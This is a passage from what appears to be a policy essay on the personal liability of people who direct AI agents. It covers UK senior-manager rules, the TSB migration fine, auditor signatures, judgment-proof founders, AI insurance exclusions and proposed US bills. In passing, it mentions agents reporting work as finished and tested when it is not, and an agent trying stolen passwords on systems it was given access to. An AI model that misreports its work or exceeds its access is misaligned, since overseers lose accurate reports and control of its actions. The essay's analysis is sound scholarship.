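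Courts also judge with hindsight. Under a negligence rule, a jury that knows a child was scalded may find the danger more obvious than it was before the release. Engineers who expect this may act as though they will be liable for bad results even if they are careful.

### What carries over to people who direct agents

Nobody has yet measured how personal liability affects people who direct AI agents. Among them, founders most closely resemble the New England bankers, since they own part of the business and make its risky decisions. If the comparison holds, founders who could lose their own savings would take fewer risks than founders who could lose only the company. But personal liability would have little effect on a founder with no savings, and insurance might remove much of its effect on everyone else.

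Liability would probably affect some decisions more than others. The companies Akey and Appel studied cut spending on prevention. For a software team, prevention includes separate backups, tests of dangerous cases and gradual releases. These are cheap enough that a moderate threat of liability could persuade a manager to pay for them. Managers also need to choose each one only once for it to protect every later release.

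The threat is less likely to make engineers more careful when they approve agents' individual changes. A banker could think about each large loan, but an engineer may have only minutes for each change. Most changes are harmless, so an engineer who approves a hundred without reading them closely will usually face no consequences. The engineer then learns from experience that the risk is small, and people already tend to underestimate their chances of punishment.

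Directing agents instead of people could make a manager more likely to be punished once a harm is known. The Sampyo chairman was acquitted partly because a chief executive and site managers stood between him and the digging. A founder who instructs agents directly has no such intermediaries. But the harm may never be traced to the founder, because no inspector visits most software companies and many injured users will never discover which program was at fault.

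*Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?* (Park and Hahn, 2024) uses game theory to show that tougher liability for managers does not guarantee fewer accidents, and that the result depends on how much control managers have over workers. Agents are easier to restrict than employees, which should make the threat of liability more effective. But where the founder cannot predict or limit what an agent does, more punishment may frighten the founder without preventing accidents.

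The threat of liability also does not give managers knowledge they lack. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Uptick in workplace fatalities wrongfoots Lee's 'war on industrial accidents'* reports that 91 workers died at construction sites with budgets below 500 million won, 19 more than a year earlier, and links the rise to low safety standards and short projects. Some of these sites may be too small for the Act to cover, so the deaths are not a clean test of its effect. Still, small software teams have similar weaknesses, since they work quickly and often have nobody whose job is safety. Jer Crane of PocketOS had strong reasons to protect the company's only live database, but did not know that the token in the file could delete it.

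Defensive paperwork may become a bigger problem with agents than it was in Korea, because an agent can write a convincing safety plan in minutes. The owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab already had AI-written procedures and production records for products that nobody had tested properly. A court that wants to reward care would learn more by checking whether the team ran tests and delayed releases that failed them than by reading the team's written procedures.

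The lesson from Kangmei applies mainly to employees. A founder who keeps the profits has a reason to accept some personal risk. But an experienced engineer can refuse a job of approving agents' changes, as the Chinese directors refused board seats. The employer may then give the job to someone junior who does not understand the risk or cannot afford to turn it down.

The European Union's new product liability rules may soon allow better tests. After 9 December 2026, freelancers who sell software will be far more exposed to liability than employed engineers. Researchers could compare how the two groups test and release software before and after that date, much as Koudijs and colleagues compared bankers who had married at different times. The researchers would have to account for how quickly the agents are changing.

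## What happens when a named person must answer in advance?

In the Korean trials, prosecutors had to show after an accident which manager had made the decisions behind it. A regulator can settle much of that question beforehand by requiring a company to name the person who will answer for each part of its business. That person then knows what the job demands before anything goes wrong, and an investigator knows whose decisions to examine first. The United Kingdom was among the first countries to do this across its financial industry.

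### The Senior Managers Regime

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission reported that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Its report led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016, insurers since December 2018 and most other financial firms since December 2019. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and insurers, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

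Before someone takes a top job, such as chief executive or head of operations, the firm must check that the person is suitable and a regulator must approve the appointment. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), firms made 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020 and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected one, although some firms may have withdrawn applications because they expected a refusal.

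Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how the statements fit together. Firms must assign certain duties, such as overseeing outsourcing, to someone.

The manager must then take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their part of the business is under control and follows the rules. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the size and complexity of the firm, and on how well the manager arranged and monitored any delegation. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began, so the regulator must prove that the manager fell short. The penalty is a fine or a ban. The duty resembles Judge Gruender's negligence reading of *Park*, except that the manager's responsibilities are set out in writing and a breach is not a crime.

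A larger group of staff below the senior managers do work that could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Their employers must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs, but regulators do not approve them.

### Has it changed how managers behave?

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry, and 83% saw improvements in their own working practices and those of close colleagues. Firms' governance staff were just as positive.

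These answers are weak evidence. The respondents in each firm were the senior manager in charge of introducing the regime and the unit that ran it, so they were judging their own work. They were also reporting to the regulator that supervised them, which is why the PRA itself advised caution. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of about 1,500 firms. That is a smaller problem than the bias, because 120 well-chosen firms could represent the rest, while asking more people in the same position would not make the answers less biased.

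The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked ordinary bank employees a more useful question, which was whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. Employees have less reason to flatter their managers in such a survey, but the mix of people surveyed changed over those years, and the survey had no comparison group outside finance. The regime reached banks, insurers and other firms at different times, which would allow a comparison like the one researchers made in Korea, but neither survey included one.

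Half the firms in the PRA's survey said the industry had become more averse to risk. Some attributed this partly to uncertainty about how much they had to document, which suggests defensive paperwork of the kind Korean companies produced. Fears about recruitment seem less justified, since 83% of firms said the regime had not made senior posts hard to fill, although a few thought it had shrunk the pool of candidates for outside directorships.

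Regulators have punished few people under the regime. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports that the FCA opened 34 investigations between March 2016 and September 2020, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, although the regime by then covered almost 50,000 firms. The FCA fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, for trying to identify a whistleblower. Because the fine was for his own act, the case did not test how far a manager must supervise others.

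By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to the law firm Macfarlanes in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. The firm expected more fines within two years. The PRA, which opened 26 investigations into individuals between 2016 and 2020, describes the regime as mainly a tool for supervision. Its officials use it to ask which manager will fix a problem, and around 70% of them said it had helped them hold individuals to account. If the regime works mainly through supervision, a count of fines understates its effect, which is then very hard to measure.

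### TSB's failed migration

The closest precedent for software is a failure at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, planning to move it to a version of Sabadell's system. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains what went wrong and why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer.

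Abarca had run SABIS, Sabadell's technology subsidiary in Spain. He joined TSB in October 2015, and TSB hired SABIS to build, test and operate the new system. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, none of which had a contract with TSB. Abarca's written responsibilities covered the bank's technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank.

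TSB first planned to switch systems in November 2017. Abarca played a key part in postponing the move once it was clear that the bank would not be ready. The new plan emphasized testing more but soon fell behind as well, and the bank departed from some of the testing principles it had just adopted. Meanwhile, the services it had moved early, including cash machines and the mobile app, had faults, some caused by defects that the tests had missed. In October 2017 the board received a risk report stating that TSB still did not understand its exposure to SABIS and its subcontractors.

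On 5 April 2018 Abarca received a letter from SABIS about its readiness. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS wrote that it felt comfortable they would reveal no cause for concern. It had asked its four most critical subcontractors for written confirmation only the day before, and three had replied. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback, a separate copy of the Lloyds system. Almost all of these assurances mentioned unfinished tests or tasks.

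The remaining tests listed in SABIS's letter finished on 17 April, but Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. That day he signed an attestation for the board, as every member of the executive committee had to, that his department was ready. The members' statements were identical except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS. It repeated what SABIS expected to have done by the switch and ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board received 972 pages of papers recommending that it go ahead, but they did not include SABIS's letter.

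TSB switched over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, along with technology in the branches. By then, returning to the old system was practically impossible. The failure affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully fix it until December. According to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings* (2023), the bank paid £32.7 million in redress to customers and a £48.65 million fine.

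The PRA found that Abarca failed to take reasonable steps to make TSB supervise SABIS properly. He did not ensure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS after the early services went wrong. He relied on SABIS's letter without enough investigation, even though it was partly a statement of expectations, and he did not check whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. Having subcontractor contracts that followed the PRA's rules was not enough.

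The regulator set the fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. It made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless.

The TSB case shows how naming someone in advance reduces the problem of many hands. The migration involved dozens of suppliers, several committees and outside consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. The PRA could start from a document that made one person responsible for the supplier and ask what that person had done. It did not have to find out who had caused the technical faults, which were mainly in configuration, capacity and coding.

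Abarca's case also shows the limits of the approach. The fine came five years after the failure and cost him about a tenth of a year's pay. He settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what a reasonable chief information officer would have done. TSB's board had ultimate oversight of the migration, but a reader who knew only about his fine could easily think he had decided alone.

People who direct agents could easily make the same mistake. An agent's report that the work is finished and every test passes resembles SABIS's letter, because both are a supplier's statement about its own work. The online shop's engineer accepted such a report without asking whether anyone had tested what happens when the bank responds late. By the PRA's reasoning, a careful person would ask which checks had actually happened, and would look again at an agent that had already caused trouble on smaller jobs.

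### Cutting back the regime while AI spreads

The British government now thinks the regime is too burdensome. In *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026), it confirmed that it would remove the annual certification of less senior staff from the statute and let regulators accept notice of some senior appointments instead of approving them first. The government and regulators aim to halve the burden. Several respondents to the consultation called the certificate a formality. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of assessments a year that added little to what they already recorded about their employees. A small minority argued that certification maintained a sense of personal responsibility below the top level.

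The regulators published detailed proposals on 22 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the FCA estimates the changes would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. Firms would still have to check that their staff are competent, and senior managers appointed by notice would have the same duties as those the regulators approve. The FCA acknowledges that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports a similar warning from lawyers. The changes could take effect in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary law.

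The proposals keep the duty to take reasonable steps, which is what mattered in Abarca's case. They mostly remove checks on whether people are suitable for their jobs, and the PRA did not suggest in its notice that Abarca was unqualified.

The authorities have also decided against a separate regime for AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators for doing too little about AI risks. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they use AI that could harm consumers. The FCA's David Geale told the committee that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for such harm, according to the committee's report as quoted by Aveni (2026), a company that sells AI tools to those firms.

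The Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, followed in July. It found that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound" (quoted in Slaughter and May, *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, 2026). The review proposed no special AI rulebook, but the FCA was expected to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the review also predicted that the Senior Managers Regime would come under increasing pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

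The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, supported using the existing rules but asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight", as Brusnahan reports in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*. The lack of clear definitions is the main gap in the regime. It establishes who must answer for an agent in a bank, but a manager deciding how much testing is enough has little more guidance than the founder of the insulin app.

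### Names on audits and accounts

Researchers have measured the effect of naming people more directly in the field of auditing. Auditors check companies' accounts, and their reports traditionally carried only the audit firm's name. From 2009, British rules required the partner who led the audit to sign in their own name. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), Joseph Carcello and Chan Li compared accounts from before and after the change. After it, companies made fewer of the unusual accounting adjustments that can disguise poor profits, and auditors more often issued qualified reports, which record a problem or a doubt. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted more pay for the added exposure.

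The timing weakens the result, because the rule arrived just after the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be strict.

A later American study found much less. Since 2017, audit firms in the United States have had to name the lead partner on a form they file with the audit regulator. *What's in a Name?* (2019), by Lauren Cunningham and colleagues, compared the affected companies with several groups that the rule had not affected at that point, and found little consistent evidence that audits improved or that fees changed.

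A difference between the two rules could explain the results. A British partner signs the report itself, while an American partner's name may appear only in a regulator's database. Signing may make a person think harder about what they are approving. But the American partners were already known to their firms, their clients and the inspectors, so publishing their names exposed them to few new people who could punish them. Publishing the name of an engineer who already appears on every commit would likewise add few such people.

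The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it is not misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. Knowingly certifying a false report can bring up to 10 years in prison, and doing so wilfully up to 20.

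Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and several testified against him, but he denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. His signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but not that he knew they were false, as the criminal offence requires. Under the British regime, a regulator would instead have asked whether he had taken reasonable steps to find out.

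In the summer of 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of the largest American companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), by Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues, found that share prices hardly reacted, whether or not a company's executives had certified on time. This suggests that investors learned little from these first certifications. But share prices show only whether investors learned something new, and an executive might have checked the accounts more carefully before signing without investors noticing.

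### Signing for code that agents wrote

Software projects have begun to apply similar rules to AI. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and all Android phones, accepts code from thousands of contributors. Since 2004, each contributor has had to add a line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's current guidance forbids AI agents from adding that line. A human must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add the line themselves and take full responsibility for it. A separate line should name the AI tool.

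The signature certifies where the code came from, not that it works. The guidance requires the person to review the code, but the signed line doesn't show whether they read it. The rule probably has force because experienced maintainers decide what enters the kernel and can refuse later work from someone who signs for bad code. An injured user gains little from the signature, because the kernel's licence disclaims liability.

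Companies can go further and require a more senior person to sign. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon, after a run of outages, had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the outages, saying that only one involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Amazon may therefore have adopted the rule in response to a problem that AI did not cause. Senior approval could still help if the senior engineers knew the systems better, but it shifts the work of reviewing changes to people who are scarcer and usually busier.

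Such approval could quickly become a formality. A senior engineer who did nothing but sign for ten colleagues, each making 3.5 changes a day, the OpenAI team's pace, would have almost 14 minutes for each change. The same person would have about 21 seconds at the rate Microsoft's Cowork team reached on its busiest day.

A signature can also mean little when the signer has plenty of time. TSB's executives had weeks to prepare their statements, yet they all signed the same words. Abarca's extra paragraph vouched for a letter about work that others expected to finish. If the form had asked which tests SABIS had completed and what had failed, he would have had to find out before filling it in. Similarly, a statement that the software charged nobody twice when the bank answered late commits an engineer to more than "the release is safe", because the engineer cannot honestly sign it without having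 run the test.

The signer also needs the power to refuse, which the junior engineer at the insulin firm hardly had in practice. A company can check whether approval is more than a formality by counting how often it delays or changes a release. A count of zero does not prove carelessness, since people may fix problems before they ask for approval, just as firms withdrew applications before the PRA could refuse them. But if senior engineers approve thousands of changes and never send one back, the company should find out whether they read them.

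Naming someone in advance helps most in large companies. In a one-person firm, everybody already knows who is responsible, and there is no one else who could refuse to sign. A founder who works alone could still borrow the written statement of duties from the British regime, which would be useful if it listed specific checks that must happen before each release. A court could then compare what the founder did with what they had promised, instead of deciding afterwards what a careful person would have thought of. Insurers or large customers could insist on such a list even where no regulator does. Several legislators also want the law to require a named person.

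## Can one person's liability match the harm that agents can do?

The person who must answer for a failure may not be able to pay for it. Carlos Abarca's £81,620 fine was about one four-hundredth of what TSB paid its customers in redress. TSB could afford that redress, but the founder of a tiny software firm may have no large company to pay for the harm. If the possible harm far exceeds everything the founder owns, the threat of damages may also be too weak to make the founder careful.

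### Losing only what you own

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), the standard economic analysis, defines people as judgment-proof when they cannot fully pay the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

Suppose a serious error in the insulin app would cause $50 million of harm. Thorough dose tests cost $300,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of such an error from 2% to 0.5%. They prevent an average of $750,000 of harm a year (1.5% of $50 million), so they are worth buying. But the founder and the firm have only $2 million between them, so the tests reduce their expected liability by only $30,000 a year (1.5% of $2 million). A founder who thinks only about money will skip the tests.

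Personal liability makes some difference. If the firm holds $500,000 of the $2 million and limited liability protects the rest, the tests reduce expected liability by only $7,500 a year. Making the founder personally liable raises that reduction to $30,000, still a tenth of what the tests cost.

Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of harm given that care, *h* the harm and *y* the person's assets. Society does best when people choose the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a person whose assets are smaller than the harm minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and so takes too little care.

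| What the founder could lose | Yearly saving from the tests if the founder always has to pay | Saving if the founder has to pay in one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| $20 million | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| $50 million | $750,000 | $75,000 |
| $200 million | $3 million | $300,000 |

The tests pay for themselves only if the founder could lose at least $20 million. If patients trace the fault and sue successfully in only one case in ten, the potential loss must be at least $200 million. That is four times the harm, so compensation alone would not persuade even a billionaire to run the tests, and a court would have to add a penalty.

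Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists often treated insolvency and escaping detection as one problem. The difference matters here because a bigger penalty can make up for rare enforcement when the founder is rich, but it does not further deter a founder who already stands to lose everything.

A negligence rule works slightly better than strict liability. Under strict liability, a founder who buys the tests still has to pay if an error gets through. Under negligence, the tests remove the liability, so they save the founder 2% of what is at stake instead of 1.5%. The founder then has reason to buy them with only $15 million at stake, though this assumes the founder knows in advance which tests a court would consider sufficient.

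Judgment-proof people also take on too many risky activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Without the tests, the insulin app causes an average of $1 million of harm a year, but its founder's expected liability is only $40,000 a year, so the founder would gain from selling it even if it earned only $50,000 a year.

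### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that the founder is risk neutral and so cares only about the average loss. Most people fear ruin more than a risk-neutral person does. A founder would buy the tests if losing $2 million felt as bad as losing $20 million does to a risk-neutral person. Some people may feel that way, but a founder who has already put everything into a risky start-up is probably less cautious than most.

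The founder in the example also knows the true risk. Someone who thought the tests would cut the risk from 20% to 5% would expect them to save $300,000 and might just buy them, so a tenfold overestimate of the danger could make up for the founder's lack of money. An underestimate would weaken the incentive to buy the tests. Nobody has long experience of how often agents cause serious harm, so founders could easily be wrong in either direction.

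Finally, the founder pays for the tests, as the owner of a small firm effectively does. A salaried manager who spends the company's money on tests may give up nothing, so even $30,000 could be enough to persuade them. The problem is therefore worst where the person who directs the agents also keeps the profits.

### Many users, few assets

A company once needed many staff and a lot of money to reach a million customers, so its assets tended to grow with the harm it could do. AI agents weaken that link because a firm of two can now serve as many patients as a large manufacturer without the manufacturer's buildings, cash or insurance.

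If a faulty dose costs each injured patient an average of $50,000, forty injured patients would use up the founder's $2 million, and a thousand would bring the harm to $50 million. The tests cost the same however many people use the app, so they become more worthwhile as it spreads. But once an error could injure forty patients, further users bring in revenue without adding to what the founder could lose.

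Software also repeats its mistakes. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a factory where a badly adjusted AI camera approves an entire defective production run, so one error produces thousands of identical claims at once. A careless human inspector would probably have caught some of the defects.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same mismatch in AI legal services, where the providers are often early-stage companies with little money. It adds that many customers turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, so they can hardly afford one to sue the provider.

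The problem is weaker for rich founders. Someone with $30 million at stake would buy the tests, because the tests would cut their expected liability by $450,000 a year. However, much of a founder's wealth may be in shares of the firm, which could be worthless by the time the injured patients win their case. The prospect of losing the firm gives the founder a reason to be careful, but it would do so even without personal liability.

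### Who pays when directors lose

Even when a director has the money, somebody else usually pays. Companies commonly promise to indemnify their directors, which means paying their legal costs and any damages. They also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which can pay when the company cannot.

Outside directors, who do not manage the company, almost never pay damages or legal costs themselves. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, searched court records and news reports and questioned lawyers, insurers and brokers about American public companies. They found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors had paid out of their own pockets, although shareholders filed more than 3,200 federal securities cases against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

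Only one of the 13 payments followed a trial. In that case, the directors of Trans Union had sold their company without informing themselves properly, and the family that controlled the buyer paid most of the damages. The family asked each director to give $135,000 to charity, and the chief executive paid for several who would have struggled to afford it. Two of the other cases were settlements after huge bankruptcies. Twelve WorldCom directors paid $24.75 million between them, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million in a related case.

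Black and colleagues concluded that outside directors with good insurance are at serious risk only when the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed the insurance, the legal claim is strong, and the people most to blame have enough money to be worth pursuing.

The study does not cover founders, executives or lawsuits over physical injuries, so it does not show how often someone like the app's founder would pay. But a small firm whose product injures a thousand people would probably meet the first two conditions, since its promise to indemnify the founder is worth nothing once it is bankrupt. The founder would then be protected by having too little money to be worth suing, and the patients would go largely uncompensated.

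### Punishing employees as well as the company

Most people who direct agents work for a company that can pay for the harm they cause. If the company is liable for all of that harm, it has every reason to make its staff careful. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) argues that the state may still have reason to punish employees, because a company can do little to them beyond withholding pay, firing them or suing them for whatever they own. The state can take more, because people who might go to prison for not paying a fine will borrow from relatives to pay it.

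In one example, an employee's mistake could cause $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and lowers the chance of the mistake from 4% to 1%, preventing $15,000 of expected harm. But if the company can only withhold about $32,000 in wages, taking care saves the employee roughly $970 on average, so the employee is careless. If the state adds a $100,000 fine, taking care saves the employee about $4,000 on average and becomes worthwhile.

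The company must pay higher wages to offset the risk of the fine, but it still gains because there are fewer accidents. Its cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $37,000, provided the court reduces the company's liability by the amount of the fine. Raising the company's liability above the harm would achieve nothing, because the company is already doing all it can to control its staff.

Polinsky and Shavell recommend strict liability for companies, so that prices reflect the harm their products do, and a negligence standard for employees. A careful employee then faces no punishment, and the state can threaten prison but rarely has to use it. They warn that mistakes by courts weaken the case for punishing employees, who may become too cautious or avoid useful work.

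For an engineer who approves agents' changes, the argument depends on what the company cannot control itself. The company can pay for dose tests and slow the agents down, so the state does not need to threaten the engineer to get these precautions. A fine might make the engineer read the changes more closely, but not if the company allows only four minutes for each. The argument also holds only if the company can pay the full damages. If it cannot, it will not push its staff to be careful either.

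### What insurers are refusing to cover

Insurance could pay for harm that exceeds a small firm's assets, but American insurers have begun to exclude AI. Most of them base their policies on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, the usual cover for injuries to outsiders and damage to their property.

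The broadest clause, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces, excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other claims "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", and its examples include code. A second clause excludes only the other claims, such as those over advertising. The third, ISO's *Exclusion – Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), applies the same wording to injuries and damage caused by a firm's products and finished work.

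Read literally, these clauses could apply to software that contains no AI. If agents wrote the water heater's control program, an insurer could argue that the child's scalds arose out of generative AI, even though the heater runs ordinary code. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said in July that no leading case had yet shown how courts would interpret the wording.

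Another clause, from the insurer W. R. Berkley, affects directors more directly. It is written for directors' and officers' policies and for professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, it excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Insurance Journal adds that it also excludes claims over a firm's AI policies and procedures and over breaches of legal duties in using AI. A founder whose policy includes this clause could have no cover against a claim that they supervised agents carelessly.

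It is unclear how many firms have lost cover. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the insurers that had filed by April to use ISO's clauses or their own versions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage counted 4,078 records of such exclusions in state filings by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. This count doesn't show how many policies carry an exclusion, because one filing can apply to many customers and an insurer need not use a clause it files. The person who co-wrote ISO's clauses told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

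Technology companies can still buy policies for losses from software errors, which Fenwick, a law firm, describes as a traditional way of covering AI failures. Those policies could cover the online shop's double charges, unless the insurer adds an exclusion like Berkley's. Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's of London, sell insurance specifically for AI, and some British insurers are rewriting their policies to include AI expressly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. But a founder with few assets to protect has little reason to buy any of this. If the app's founder bought $50 million of cover, 96% of the premium would go toward losses that the founder could never have paid.

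### Making someone else's money count

For that reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance can solve the problem only if the law makes it compulsory. Full cover for the app would cost about $1 million a year without the tests and $250,000 with them, before the insurer's expenses and profit. Spending $300,000 on the tests would therefore save the founder $750,000 in premiums, giving the founder the same reason to buy them as society has. Injured patients would also receive full compensation.

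This works only if the insurer can check that the tests happen. Otherwise, an insured founder no longer stands to lose anything and may take even less care. Software insurers could probably check automatic records of dose tests, separate backups and gradual releases, but they would struggle to find out whether an engineer had read a change before approving it. Compulsory insurance would therefore help most with precautions that leave a record.

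Compulsory insurance also shuts some people out. A free app might do far more good than harm but earn nothing to pay the premium. And if insurers refuse to cover AI at any price, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban on small firms.

Minimum capital rules would let only people or firms with enough assets release dangerous software. In the example, a $20 million minimum would be enough to make them buy the tests. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such rules can work better than insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because owners keep their own money at risk. But the rules would exclude careful founders along with careless ones, and nearly every two-person firm would have too little capital to qualify. Compulsory insurance would at least admit a small firm that could pay the premium.

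Regulators can also ban people from a trade, as the American government did with the Purdue executives. A ban takes away future earnings, which even people without savings have. If it cost the founder $3 million over a career, the founder would have $5 million at stake, and the tests would be worth $75,000 a year to them, still far below $300,000. A ban would have less effect on someone close to retirement or able to earn as much elsewhere, and it is hard to enforce in software, where nobody needs a licence to publish a program. But even if the threat of a ban does not deter a careless founder, the ban itself stops them from running another medical app.

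Prison is the one threat that does not depend on how much money a person has. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treated it as a second-best option when a person's assets limit the effect of a fine. To make the founder buy the tests under strict liability, prison would have to seem as bad as losing another $18 million. Several years might seem that bad to many people, but the three months the DeCosters received probably would not. Under negligence the figure falls to $13 million, and a careful founder would not go to prison. If only one case in ten led to a conviction, prison would have to seem ten times as bad. It also costs the public money and pays the patients nothing.

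The law could instead make the model's developer liable for whatever the founder cannot pay. According to FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on vicarious liability, economists agree that this is more likely to help the more the harm exceeds the assets of the person who caused it. A large developer could pay $50 million. It also controls the model's default settings and can block some dangerous actions, but it seldom knows what a customer is building or whether the customer tests it. It has almost no control over a model that anyone can download and change.

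*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that it is hard to prove anyone should have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do, so patients might lose if they had to show that the developer was careless. Developers could also argue that a user who got round the model's safeguards broke the causal chain. The paper would accept that defence only when the user's method was sophisticated, so that developers could not use it to excuse weak safeguards.

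Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but it would make developers pay for risks that their customers chose. Developers would probably raise prices to cover the cost, or refuse to supply medical products unless the customer had insurance or could show test results. The founder would still have $2 million at stake, because the developer would pay only the remainder.

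## What rules for people who direct agents have been proposed?

Most of the rules that American lawmakers proposed in 2026 would hold AI developers responsible for harm, and few deal with the person who sets an agent's task. None of the federal bills had become law by early December, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objected that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is right about some criminal cases, but the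 victim may still be able to sue for negligence.

At the administration's request, the heads of several leading AI companies also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026, covering internal risk controls, independent audits and board-level oversight of safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). It therefore creates no new liability, but breaking it could still have legal consequences. A company that advertises audits and skips them may be deceiving the public, which the FTC can pursue, and a jury could treat the promised precautions as evidence of what a careful company does. The commitment places no duties on people who only use the companies' models.

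### Separate rules for operators and developers

The AI Agent Accountability Act deals with users most directly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it around the time of Hawley's hearing on the Hugging Face incident. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it covers only hacking. It has one rule for operators, who run an agent, and another for developers.

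Descriptions of the proposed rule for operators differ on whether it requires knowledge or only recklessness. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language account, describes criminal and civil liability for operators who know that their agent will "recklessly" cause hacking damage. Hawley has described the test as reckless deployment. A founder who has seen an agent try stolen passwords, and still gives it access to a customer's systems, is probably reckless. But that founder seldom knows that the agent will do damage, so a rule that required knowledge would rarely apply. A recklessness rule would fill a gap, because the present Act punishes reckless damage only after an intentional, unauthorised entry.

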